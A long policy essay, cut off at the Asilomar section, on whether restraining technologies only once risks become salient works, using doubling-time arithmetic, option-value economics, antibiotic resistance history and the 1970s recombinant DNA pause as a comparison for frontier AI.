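# Does Waiting Until Risks Become Salient Work? The Record of Biotechnology and the Case of Frontier AI

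## The waiting strategy and the conditions under which it works

The waiting strategy is to pursue a new technology's benefits now and restrain the technology only once its dangers have become salient. A danger is salient when it is on the agenda of people able to restrain the technology, as shown by an official inquiry, a moratorium or formal rule-making. Expert warnings alone, however strong, do not count as evidence of salience.

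Biotechnology has a long record of this strategy and of departures from it, from antibiotics in the 1940s through recombinant DNA (genes joined from different organisms), research on dangerous pathogens, made-to-order DNA, and the editing of genes in patients and embryos. The latest case is mirror life, a kind of organism that would be built from mirror-image molecules and that nobody has yet made. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now raises the same question of when to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for which over 100 independent experts gave guidance, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems gain abilities quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Early action can lock in measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

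A government can therefore err by acting too late or by responding to a false alarm, a danger that prompts restraint but later proves absent or much smaller than feared. A fair test of the waiting strategy has to count both kinds of error.

### The case for waiting

People who restrain a technology early know little about it, so they often restrict the wrong things. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, points out that labels such as "nanotechnology", "synthetic biology" and "artificial intelligence" each cover activities with quite different risks. A rule based on such a label restricts harmless work and misses dangerous work. Legislators who tried to ban cloning and stem-cell research defined the bans so clumsily that researchers easily got around them. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) mentions early attempts to regulate cyberspace as further examples of rules that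 reached too far. Bad rules also don't simply lapse once people notice their flaws, because firms build their compliance departments around them and established companies may come to like the barrier to newcomers.

Restraint also delays or prevents benefits, and the people who lose them are hard to identify. A patient who dies because a treatment arrived five years late does not appear in any accident report. Parson, who favours more precaution than most regulators now practise, grants that the main and most direct effects of innovation are usually good, which is why people adopt it voluntarily. Some advocates go further and place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology, as the philosopher Max More does in his "proactionary principle".

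The best argument for waiting, though, is that some dangers can't be predicted by reasoning alone, because they depend on what people do with a technology, and nobody knows that until people have it. Use also produces warning events, which reveal a danger while doing much less harm than it could, and engineers learn from them. History supports the strategy on this point. According to Parson, industrial countries "put millions of dirty cars on the road first" and cleaned them up afterwards, and most of the big successes of environmental and safety regulation over four decades followed a similar course. Advocates of control commonly failed in their first attempt or two. But as traffic and output grew, the harm became harder to dismiss as too small to act on, while engineers showed that the remedies cost less than industry had feared.

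Parson counts control that lags behind and then catches up as a success only if nature is "sufficiently forgiving", so that no sudden collapse or irreversible change happens in the interval. The physical mechanisms in these cases were also familiar, even where the machines were new. Civil aviation and nuclear power, two other industries with good safety records, support waiting less than they seem to. Their operators learned from small failures, but designers had already built many redundant safeguards into the systems, and a fairly small number of competent organisations ran them under strict control.

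### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made the standard objection to waiting in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know that it has or will have them and can still change it, and that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes one version of his argument: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time everyone can see the need, change is expensive and takes years.

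His example was the car (Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). In 1908, a government could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but it could not have foreseen smog, lead in petrol or the drain on oil reserves. By the time these problems were visible, governments could change very little about cars quickly.

A technology gets harder to control partly because other things come to depend on it. Roads, suburbs, refineries and jobs depend on the car, for example, so changing the car means changing them too. Collingridge called this entrenchment. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling point out other obstacles he identified that later writers mostly pass over. Competition can lead firms or countries to focus on doing the same thing faster, so that nobody explores alternatives. Experts whose careers and funding depend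 on a technology tend to shield it from criticism. Scale is also an obstacle. In studies of nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, Collingridge found that long lead times, huge units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure made mistakes slow and expensive to undo.

Collingridge thought people could still control technology, although his dilemma, taken at its starkest, rules out both early and late control. He distrusted forecasting and thought that people choosing a new technology decide in ignorance, without even a list of the possible outcomes, so his remedy was to make decisions that are easy to correct. He called a decision corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can soon repair it. In practice this favours small units over large ones, low sunk costs, several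 technical options kept open in parallel, and monitoring for as long as the technology is in use. Genus and Stirling complain, fairly, that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the remedy.

Croy raises a serious difficulty for the remedy. Correctability costs money, and the buyer has to decide how much of it to buy. Nobody in 1908 could have priced a monitoring system for air pollution, since nobody had the pollution in mind. The money is also wasted if the mistakes that turn up are rare or trivial, and where a problem is urgent (his examples include the search for a cure for AIDS), a less flexible path may be better. So the advice to stay correctable depends on some ability to predict, which Collingridge denied that people have. Croy answers that predictability is a matter of degree, and that the consequences of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast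 than those of a petrol car in 1908. Where little is known, he would have developers pursue some correctable designs without requiring every design to be correctable.

This seems right, but it only weakens the dilemma. Other authors try to solve one side of it or the other. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two approaches, which are to keep regulation agile enough to follow new knowledge, or to study early on which futures a technology might bring and which rules people in those futures would accept. A defender of waiting needs agile regulation, which works only if the technology stays correctable during the wait. That depends on when the risks become clear and when the technology becomes too hard to change.

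### Salience, thresholds and the four dates

Four dates make it possible to compare technologies: the first expert warning, the point at which the risk became salient, the first serious harm, and the first binding rule. A binding rule has legal force or is a condition of funding, unlike a voluntary norm.

The gap between warning and salience varies widely. Once chemists had explained how chlorofluorocarbons destroy the ozone layer, the issue reached policymakers quickly. Climate change took much longer. According to Parson, scientists had understood its basic mechanism for more than a century before it reached the policy agenda, and had confirmed two to three decades beforehand that it could matter on a large scale. The knowledge existed, but the people with power to act were not using it. A strategy that relies on salience therefore adds this delay to any delay in the science.

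The response lag is the time from salience to a restraint that works in practice. It can last longer than the gap between the second date and the fourth, because a binding rule may cover only part of the problem, go unenforced, or leave out the firms that matter. The date of first serious harm depends on attribution, and investigators sometimes take years to establish that a given technology or actor caused a given harm, or never do.

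In some cases no serious harm has occurred, so the third date is blank. The restraint may have worked, or the danger may have been a false alarm. Parson raises a third possibility about research that some experts feared might end in catastrophe: the people involved took "a perilous step" and were lucky. A few decades with few deaths cannot show which explanation is right when the feared event is both rare and enormous.

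How much the dates matter depends on the kind of threshold. A sharp threshold is a point, known in advance, at which a technology suddenly becomes dangerous, as when a nuclear chain reaction becomes self-sustaining. Engineers can calculate that point and keep a margin below it, so nobody has to wait for harm to know where to stop. With a gradual threshold, a technology goes from safe to dangerous through many small steps, none of which is clearly the crossing. This is the hardest case for the waiting strategy, because each step looks much like the one before, and anyone who accepted the last step has little reason to refuse the next. Since it is never obvious when to raise the alarm, somebody has to choose a level at which to do so, and that choice can remain wrong for a long time. Collingridge's cautionary example was Kehoe, the dominant expert on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings,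 according to Genus and Stirling, came to set an erroneous limit for safe exposure.

### How much time a warning leaves

The waiting strategy works only if officials can restrain a danger after it becomes salient but before the harm becomes irreversible. If the danger becomes salient in year 10 and officials need three years to restrain it, the point of no return must come after year 13. The strategy can therefore fail because the danger becomes salient too late or because officials respond too slowly.

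For a danger that grows at a steady rate the condition has a simple form. Suppose the danger doubles every *d* years. Let *A* be the level that raises the alarm and *U* the level that society cannot accept. After *t* years the danger has grown from *A* to *A* × 2^(*t*/*d*). Setting this equal to *U* and solving for *t* gives the time available:

*t* = *d* × log₂(*U*/*A*)

Suppose the unacceptable level is 16 times the alarm level, or four doublings above it. If each doubling takes five years, there are 20 years to act after the alarm, and a response that takes three years is fast enough. If each doubling takes six months, there are only two years, and the same response is too late. The two cases differ only in the speed of growth, since the institutions are equally competent and the alarm sounds at the same level.

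Sounding the alarm sooner gains little time when a danger grows fast. Halving the alarm level gains one doubling time, which is five years in the slow case and six months in the fast one. To leave three years for a response, the alarm can wait until the danger reaches about two-thirds of the unacceptable level in the slow case, but it has to sound at one sixty-fourth in the fast case. A danger that small will look negligible to most people and will be hard to tell apart from noise. Officials who respond to signals that faint will also respond to many that mean nothing, so with a fast danger they must choose between acting late and accepting frequent false alarms.

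METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has found doubling times of months in the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) reports that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 for the leading models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, as of October 2026, gives METR's fit for the period since 2023 as a doubling about every 129 days, with a range of 104 to 158. Task length measures ability, and a model's danger need not grow at the same rate, but these figures give realistic speeds at which to consider the timing condition.

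| Doubling time | Time from the alarm to 16 times its level | Alarm level that leaves three years, as a share of the unacceptable level |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20 years | about 2/3 |
| 7 months | 2.3 years | about 1/35 |
| 6 months | 2 years | 1/64 |
| 129 days | 1.4 years | about 1/360 |

The formula is crude, since real dangers speed up, stall, or reach a ceiling, and the response lag is partly a matter of choice. Governments can shorten it by passing the enabling law or hiring inspectors in advance. Where growth is fast, cutting a year from the response lag does more good than halving the alarm level again.

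### Irreversibility and option value

The timing condition depends on when harm becomes irreversible, and economists have worked out how irreversibility affects decisions. Working independently, Arrow and Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, 1974) and Henry (*Investment decisions under uncertainty*, 1974) studied choices such as whether to build on wild land. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He showed that a planner who replaces each uncertain future benefit with a single expected value will choose the irreversible course too often. This result does not depend on risk aversion.

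The choice between preserving a forest and converting it to farmland shows why. The owners can convert a preserved forest later, but they cannot restore a cleared one. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual of cost-benefit analysis, gives a numerical example. Preserving the forest throughout yields 320 if it turns out to be very valuable, say because of its genetic resources, and 60 if it turns out to be of little value. Preserving it at first and farming it later yields 140 in either case. If the two outcomes are equally likely, owners who commit now to permanent preservation can expect 190, the average of 320 and 60. Owners who wait to find out which forest they have before choosing can expect 230, the average of 320 and 140, and the extra 40 comes entirely from being able to use what they learn.

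Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form. Write *B*(0, *θ*) for the later benefit without development and *B*(1, *θ*) for the later benefit with it, where *θ* stands for whatever is still unknown. For someone who has not yet developed the land, the option value is

E[max{*B*(0, *θ*), *B*(1, *θ*)}] − max{E[*B*(0, *θ*)], E[*B*(1, *θ*)]}

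The first term is the expected result of learning and then choosing, and the second is the result of choosing now on the basis of averages. The first can never be smaller than the second, so the option's value is never negative. Economists have debated how general this result is. Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved it for all-or-nothing choices and for linear benefits. Other economists later found conditions under which it seemed to fail when people can develop a little at a time. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) reply in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that several of those conditions are stricter than necessary, and that the true exceptions are special and probably unimportant in practice.

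In the forest example, waiting means postponing development, which is irreversible. The waiting strategy instead lets the technology go ahead and postpones restraint, so option value does not always support it. Option value supports the strategy when the restraint is harder to undo than the technology, for instance when a ban would scatter a research community that took decades to form. It counts against the strategy when the technology is harder to undo, as with a self-replicating organism released into the wild. Often both are hard to undo. The OECD describes climate policy this way, because money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered and warming cannot be reversed.

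Delay of either kind has value only if people learn something during it. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that postponing an action helps only if the later decision will be better informed or the action itself will have become more worthwhile, and that the benefits may shrink in the meantime. The word "irreversible" is also less informative than it appears. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs one way. The timing condition depends on how much it would cost to restore something close to the earlier state, and how long that would take.

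### The price of a late warning

An invented example puts these pieces together. A technology offers a benefit of 10. There is a 5% chance that it carries a serious danger. If the danger is real and people miss it, they lose 1,000. If it is real and they catch it in time, dealing with it costs 20. They keep the benefit of 10 either way, and abandoning the technology is worth zero. Let *p* be the probability that, if the danger is real, a warning comes early enough to act on. Then going ahead is worth

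10 − 0.05 × [20*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*)]

The bracket comes to 118 when *p* is 0.9 and 510 when *p* is 0.5, so going ahead is worth 4.1 in the first case and minus 15.5 in the second. Going ahead breaks even when *p* is about 0.82. The technology, its benefit and the odds of danger are the same in each case, so whether waiting works here depends only on how reliable the warning is.

The timing condition is one source of *p*. Suppose experts agree that a danger, if real, will double either every five years or every six months, and that the response will take three years. If the alarm is set at a sixteenth of the unacceptable level, the warning comes in time only in the slow case. Experts who think the two speeds equally likely should put *p* at 0.5. On these numbers they should not go ahead, because that would require about 82% confidence in the slow case.

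The probability of danger matters just as much. If it is 2% instead of 5%, a warning that works about half the time is good enough. At 1%, going ahead breaks even with no warning at all. Much of the disagreement over waiting is therefore about this probability, for which there is seldom good evidence.

The example also shows how much Collingridge's remedy can help and where Croy's objection applies. Suppose developers can give up 3 of their 10 units of benefit by releasing the technology slowly and monitoring it closely, and that this raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.9. Going ahead is then worth 1.1 instead of minus 15.5, so the precaution is well worth taking. If the chance of danger were half of one per cent, developers would give up the same 3 units to save only about 2. Nobody can tell which situation they are in without a rough forecast of the danger.

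So far the example leaves out false alarms. Suppose the alarm sometimes goes off when there is no danger, and the response costs 20 whether or not the danger is real. With *p* at 0.9, the gain of 4.1 disappears once the alarm sounds in about 22% of the harmless cases. A more sensitive alarm raises *p* but also the number of false alarms. A less costly, reversible response eases the problem because people can then tolerate being wrong fairly often.

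### When gradual capability hides a sharp threshold in harm

Both the doubling formula and learning from small incidents depend on moderate harm arriving well before disaster. Infectious disease shows how this condition can fail even when the underlying capability changes smoothly.

Let *R* be the average number of people each infected person infects. One infected person who enters a population infects *R* others on average, they infect *R*² more, and so on. When *R* is below 1, the series 1 + *R* + *R*² + … has a finite sum, 1/(1 − *R*), which is the average number of cases per introduction, including the first. That is 2 cases at an *R* of 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. When *R* is above 1, the sum has no limit, and the outbreak can keep growing until immunity spreads or people change their behaviour.

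Suppose that a pathogen becomes steadily more transmissible, with *R* rising from zero by 0.1 a year. After five years an introduction causes 2 cases on average, after nine years it causes 10, and after ten years *R* reaches 1. Nearly all of the increase in harm comes near the end, even though *R* rises at a constant rate. Health officials who wait for an average outbreak of 10 cases before acting have one year left. If they wait for an average of 100, they have about five weeks. A response that takes three years would have to begin when *R* was 0.7 and an introduction caused between three and four cases on average, which few governments would regard as an emergency.

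Observers may not notice when *R* rises above 1. *R* is an average, so when it is only slightly above 1, most introductions still die out by chance after a few cases. Observers who count cases would keep seeing small outbreaks for a while, much like those of the year before, and could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the danger was stable.

The same arithmetic applies to neutrons in a nuclear reactor. The reactor's threshold counts as sharp because physicists know which quantity to watch and can measure it as it nears 1, long before any harm. Epidemiologists also know which quantity to watch, but they cannot measure *R* directly for a pathogen that has never spread among people. They have to infer it from animals and laboratory work, and the first reliable measurement may come from the outbreak itself.

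## Antibiotics: an early warning and a slow response

Antibiotics become less effective through natural selection. A few cells in a large population of bacteria may carry a gene that lets them survive a drug, for instance by making an enzyme that breaks it down. The drug kills the other bacteria, and the survivors multiply and spread to other people through hands, food and water. Many bacteria can also pass such genes to other species of bacteria. Every use of an antibiotic, including a correct prescription, therefore favours resistance a little.

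Most of the harm from the resistance that a prescription promotes falls on people other than the patient. Suppose a child has an ear infection that would almost certainly clear up by itself. An antibiotic would lower the child's risk of death by one in a million, but the resistance it promotes would add a risk of one in 100,000, spread over other people in later years. The prescription would do ten times as much harm as good, yet a doctor who thinks only of the patient would write it, and nobody would ever connect it with a death. If the child had pneumonia and the drug lowered the risk of death by one in ten, the benefit would clearly outweigh the same risk to others.

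The threshold here is gradual. Doctors and farmers have given billions of doses, and no single dose made penicillin unreliable.

### Warnings in the 1940s

The first evidence that bacteria could resist penicillin came before doctors had treated anyone with the purified drug. In *An Enzyme from Bacteria able to Destroy Penicillin* (1940), Abraham and Chain, two members of the Oxford team that turned penicillin into a medicine, reported laboratory evidence that bacteria can produce an enzyme that destroys it. Alexander Fleming, who had discovered penicillin, warned the public about resistance in his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (1945). He said that bacteria easily became resistant in the laboratory when exposed to doses too small to kill them, and that the same thing had occasionally happened in patients. His advice was "If you use penicillin, use enough," and he illustrated it with an imagined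 Mr X, who buys penicillin for a sore throat, takes too little, and passes the now resistant bacteria to his wife, who dies of pneumonia because her treatment fails.

Fleming was right about the danger of resistance, but his advice to take enough penicillin was only partly right. Full doses also select for resistance, so taking enough helps only if the patient needed the drug in the first place. Britain restricted penicillin to prescription in 1947, which addressed self-medication but left doctors free to prescribe as much as they liked.

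Mary Barber, a bacteriologist at Hammersmith Hospital in London, measured penicillin resistance in staphylococci, common bacteria that infect wounds and blood. She found very few resistant strains before 1944. *The Silent Pandemic*, a history of resistance, reports that their share then rose from 12.5% in April 1946 to 38% in June 1947 and 59% in 1948. Between April 1946 and June 1947, the number of sensitive strains for each resistant one fell from seven to fewer than two, so the ratio of resistant to sensitive strains doubled about every seven months. At that pace, resistance would have taken about two years to climb from 1% to 12.5%, and penicillin would still have worked against at least seven in eight infections throughout that time.

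Barber linked the rise to a few resistant strains spreading inside the hospital. At St Thomas' Hospital, where she worked next, she found that nurses were helping to carry such strains from patient to patient, which larger doses would not have stopped.

By the early 1950s, hospitals everywhere had penicillin-resistant staphylococci, but nobody was looking for them systematically outside hospitals. *The changing epidemiology of Staphylococcus aureus?* notes that experts kept recommending penicillin against staphylococci into the early 1970s because they believed strains in the wider community were still mostly sensitive. The first thorough account of where the resistant strains were came out only in 1969, and drew on more than 2,000 blood samples sent to a Copenhagen institute.

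### Antibiotics in animal feed

Farmers had meanwhile found another use for the drugs. Animals that happened to eat feed contaminated with the microbe that makes tetracycline grew faster, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved antibiotics in feed in 1951. Farmers gave these "growth promoters" to healthy animals without needing a vet's prescription. The doses were too low to treat disease, which was close to the conditions Fleming had warned about. According to *Race Against Antimicrobial Resistance Requires Coordinated Action*, people recognised the danger only when researchers found that pigs and chickens on tetracycline feed carried tetracycline-resistant *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium.

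In 1968 the British government, under pressure from scientists and the public, set up a committee under the biologist Michael Swann. Its 1969 report called for a ban on penicillin and tetracyclines as growth promoters. Britain adopted the ban, and the report influenced a 1970 European Community directive, which *Policies and strategies to control antimicrobial resistance in livestock production* identifies as the Community's first limit on these uses. But *Toxic confusion*, a history of antibiotic regulation in West Germany, concludes that the British reforms reduced neither antibiotic use nor resistance.

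Two loopholes help explain the failure. One was that Swann's committee allowed growth promoters that had little or no use as medicines, assuming that resistance to them would not affect patients. Avoparcin qualified because doctors did not use it, but it is chemically similar to vancomycin, which hospitals reserved for infections that other drugs could no longer treat. *Regulation of Antibiotic Use in Livestock* explains that avoparcin in poultry feed produced enterococci (gut bacteria that can cause serious infections in hospital patients) that were also resistant to vancomycin.

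The other loophole was that vets could still prescribe penicillin and tetracyclines to prevent disease, often for a whole herd and mixed into its feed. On a crowded farm, a drug given this way could prevent disease and promote growth at the same time. *Veterinary Diagnostic Practice and the Use of Rapid Tests in Antimicrobial Stewardship* points out that British vets sold the antibiotics they prescribed, so they had a financial reason to keep prescribing them.

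Sweden banned all antibiotics for growth promotion in 1986, when nearly all Swedish pig and broiler feed contained them. *Successful Prevention of Antimicrobial Resistance in Animals* traces the ban to a debate about whether consumers wanted meat that depended on routine drugs, after which the Swedish farmers' federation adopted a restrictive policy in 1981 and requested a total ban in 1984. When Sweden joined the European Union in 1995, the EU asked it for scientific evidence to justify keeping the ban.

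The United States took much longer. In 1977 the FDA proposed to withdraw its approval of penicillin and most uses of tetracyclines in feed. Farm groups and drug companies objected, committees in Congress told the agency to do more research first, and the FDA never held the hearings the law required. It formally dropped the proposals in 2011. It then asked drug companies to remove growth promotion from the labels of medically important antibiotics, and they had all done so by January 2017, which made that use illegal. Farmers also needed a vet's authorisation for the remaining uses in feed and water. Sales of these drugs for livestock fell by a third that year.

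### What Denmark measured

Denmark banned avoparcin in 1995 and another growth promoter, virginiamycin, in 1998. It also began to monitor resistance in animals, food and people, so its experience is the best evidence of what such restrictions do.

Resistance fell quickly in broiler chickens. Danish researchers found that about 73% of the *Enterococcus faecium* they sampled from broilers in 1995 could survive vancomycin and related drugs, compared with about 6% in 2000. In pigs, the share stayed at around 20% for some years after the ban and fell to 6% only after farmers also cut their use of tylosin, an unrelated antibiotic. The genes for resistance to the two drugs were on the same piece of DNA, so tylosin had continued to favour bacteria resistant to both. Resistance can therefore be partly reversible, but withdrawing the drug that caused it is not always enough.

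Danish farmers had given up all growth promoters by the end of 1999, some of them voluntarily. By 2001 total antibiotic use in Danish livestock was 54% below its 1994 peak. An expert panel convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2002 found that broilers needed slightly more feed, but that savings on drugs offset the cost. Newly weaned piglets had more diarrhoea, and for a while vets treated more of them. The panel put the cost at about one euro per pig, or roughly 1% of production costs, and Danish pig farming kept growing.

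The EU banned the last antibiotic growth promoters in 2006. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) reports that almost 20% of its member countries still use growth promoters, and that at least 11% use drugs of the highest importance to human medicine, such as colistin, for this purpose.

### Counting the deaths

*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (2022), from the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project, was the first worldwide count of the harm. It counts deaths in two ways, because the total depends on what would have happened without resistance. Deaths *attributable* to resistance would not have occurred if the same infections had responded to drugs. Deaths *associated* with resistance would not have occurred if the patients had had no infection. If 100 people die from resistant infections and 75 of them would have died even if the drugs had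 worked, then 100 deaths are associated with resistance and 25 are attributable to it, which is close to the ratio in the paper.

The researchers estimated that 1.27 million deaths in 2019 were attributable to bacterial antimicrobial resistance and 4.95 million were associated with it. A later study from the project, *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, revised these figures slightly and added other years.

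| Year | Attributable deaths | Associated deaths | Attributable deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.06 million | 4.78 million | 19.8 |
| 2019 (revised) | 1.20 million | 4.94 million | 15.5 |
| 2021 | 1.14 million | 4.71 million | 14.5 |
| 2050 (forecast) | 1.91 million | 8.22 million | 20.4 |

The researchers also forecast 39.1 million attributable deaths from 2025 to 2050. All these numbers come from statistical models that fill large gaps in the data, especially for poor countries.

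The number of deaths hardly changed between 1990 and 2019 because large opposing trends nearly cancelled out. Better prevention and treatment of sepsis (the body's life-threatening reaction to infection) lowered annual associated deaths by about 3.1 million. Population growth and ageing added 2.5 million, and the growing share of infections that were resistant added about 675,000. Attributable deaths fell by 60% among children under five and rose by almost 90% among people over 70. Larger and older populations also account for most of the forecast rise to 2050. The age-adjusted rate of attributable deaths is forecast to fall slightly, from 14.2 per 100,000 in 2022 to 12.4 in 2050.

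Earlier forecasts were more alarming. A review that the British government commissioned in 2014 projected ten million deaths a year by 2050, about five times the project's forecast of attributable deaths. That figure did much to get governments' attention, though other researchers criticised it from the start.

### Surveillance and policy in 2025 and 2026

In 2023, the latest year covered by WHO's surveillance, about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide were resistant to antibiotic treatment. PAHO's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025) reports that resistance rose between 2018 and 2023 for over 40% of the antibiotics monitored, typically by 5–15% a year. CIDRAP's *WHO*, a news report on the same data, gives a range from one in ten infections in Europe to one in three in WHO's Southeast Asian and Eastern Mediterranean regions.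 Testing may explain some of that gap, since hospitals with few laboratories tend to test patients whose treatment has already failed.

At the United Nations in 2024, governments committed to cutting deaths associated with resistance by 10% by 2030. In May 2026 they adopted a ten-year plan built around that target (WHO, *The World Health Assembly adopts updated Global Action Plan on Antimicrobial Resistance*, 2026). The plan is not legally binding. The project's forecast is that attributable deaths will instead rise by about 13% between 2022 and 2030.

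Governments have found it much easier to write plans against antimicrobial resistance than to fund them and carry them out. WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) reports that 173 countries have national plans, up from 79 in 2017, but only 22% of countries say theirs is funded and fully carried out. Only 36% have a national reference laboratory equipped to test for the main resistant bacteria and fungi. *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026) also reports that action is lagging far behind the 2024 commitments.

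### Did waiting fail?

The four dates for this case are easiest to fix for farms, where governments eventually imposed binding limits.

| Date | Year | Event |
|---|---|---|
| First expert warning | 1945 | Fleming's Nobel lecture |
| First serious harm | Late 1940s | Resistant staphylococci spread through hospitals |
| Salience | 1968 | Britain sets up the Swann committee |
| First binding rule | 1970 | European Community directive on growth promoters |

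The date of harm is the least certain, because nobody counted the patients whose infections penicillin failed to cure. The date when the risk became salient could arguably be earlier too, since another British committee examined antibiotics in feed in the early 1960s and saw no need for new limits.

The first binding rule came only two years after the risk became salient, but a substantial response took much longer. *Antimicrobial drug use in food-producing animals and associated human health risks* dates concrete action by governments to nearly two decades after the Swann report, which is fair given how little the first rules achieved. Counting from 1968, Sweden took 18 years to ban all growth promoters, the EU as a whole took 38, and the United States took 49 to adopt a narrower restriction.

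This looks like a clear failure of the waiting strategy. Experts had described the danger 23 years before it became salient, and hospitals had seen it for about 20 years. Restricting growth promoters turned out to be cheap when governments finally did it. The cost in Denmark was one euro per pig, which suggests that the farm lobby's objections, which helped stall the FDA for decades, greatly overstated what was at stake.

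It is not known how many lives an earlier farm ban would have saved, because researchers still disagree about how much of the resistance in human patients comes from farms. Resistant staphylococci would have evolved in hospitals even if farms had used no antibiotics. Much of the selection for resistance happens in human medicine, where few governments limit how much doctors may prescribe even now. The 1.14 million deaths from resistance in 2021 therefore cannot all be attributed to Britain and the FDA acting late on feed.

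A defender of waiting can also point to the benefits of using antibiotics widely. *The History of Infectious Diseases and Medicine* describes a sharp fall in deaths from tuberculosis, gastroenteritis and other infections after the Second World War, as antibiotics came into use. Even in 2019, deaths attributable to resistance were only about a seventh of all deaths from bacterial infection. Many people still die because they can't get antibiotics. The project's researchers estimate that better care for severe infections and wider access to antibiotics would prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, including deaths from infections that are not resistant. They estimate that a steady supply of new drugs for the group of bacteria that is hardest to treat would prevent 11 million. If governments had responded to Fleming's warning by rationing penicillin to the sick, they might well have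 caused more deaths than they prevented.

But governments could have protected the treatment of sick people and still stopped farmers from feeding the same drugs to healthy animals. The benefits of antibiotics justify the pneumonia prescription in the example above, but they do little to justify the ear infection prescription, and even less to justify a growth promoter that saves a farmer a euro.

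The defence that new drugs would keep pace with resistance was reasonable for about 20 years. Drug companies brought more than 20 classes of antibiotic to market between the 1940s and 1962, and when penicillin failed against staphylococci, doctors soon had methicillin. But *Bacterial Natural Product Drug Discovery for New Antibiotics* counts no new class between 1962 and 2000, and WHO's *Draft updated global action plan on antimicrobial resistance 2026–2036* (2026) still describes the pipeline as stagnant. Swann's committee met six years into that gap and could not have known how long it would last. By the time the gap was obvious, decades of use by farmers and doctors had made the existing drugs less effective.

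## Recombinant DNA: restraint before any harm

To make recombinant DNA, biologists usually start with a plasmid, a small loop of DNA separate from a bacterium's chromosome. They cut it open with an enzyme, splice in a piece of DNA from another species, and put the loop back into a bacterium, which copies the foreign DNA each time it divides. The insert is seldom more than one gene in a cell that has thousands of its own, so the bacterium's genes are still almost all bacterial, as Talbot explains in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

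Biologists wanted to use recombinant DNA to study genes and to make bacteria produce scarce proteins such as insulin. Some also feared that a harmless bacterium might acquire a gene that caused cancer, produced a toxin or conferred antibiotic resistance, and then escape. Scientists halted some of their own experiments before anyone had been harmed, and binding rules followed within two years. Governments, by contrast, responded to antibiotic resistance decades after the first warnings and the first harm.

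### A tumour virus and a gut bacterium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of the monkey virus SV40 to see whether the virus could carry foreign genes into animal cells. His student Janet Mertz wanted to know whether the common gut bacterium *E. coli* would copy the viral DNA. SV40 caused tumours in hamsters and made human cells in culture look like tumour cells.

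Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York that June, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object to putting genes from a tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in people. Fredrickson (1991), who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) during most of the controversy, writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that step in the autumn. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states instead that Berg had never meant to put the hybrid DNA into bacteria deliberately. In both accounts, he stopped because he could not be sure that it was safe.

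Pollack's worry had some basis in experience. Manufacturers had grown polio vaccine in monkey kidney cells, and around 1960 researchers discovered that some batches contained live SV40. Many vaccinated people had antibodies to it. In January 1973 Berg brought about 100 scientists to Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to discuss the hazards of such viruses. They found no good evidence that any known virus caused cancer in people, and the records of several million vaccine recipients showed no change in cancer rates.

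### The call for a pause

Meanwhile the technique had become much easier. In 1972 researchers in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends on the DNA it cuts, so that any two pieces cut with it will join. Herbert Boyer described what the enzyme could do at the Gordon conference on nucleic acids in June 1973. Two listeners asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Soll, for a discussion of the hazards. The next morning, after about half an hour, the participants still there voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. The letter warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and asked for a committee to study the problem (Singer and Soll, 1973).

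The Academy gave the job to Berg. Other scientists were by then asking for plasmids for the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that he had given up, which he said in Time's *Doomsday* had shocked him. His committee met for one day in April 1974. Its letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), appeared in July and asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would give antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, to bacteria that lacked it. The second would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses. The letter also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting.

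The signatories acknowledged that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research. They could not enforce the pause, but as far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

### Asilomar, February 1975

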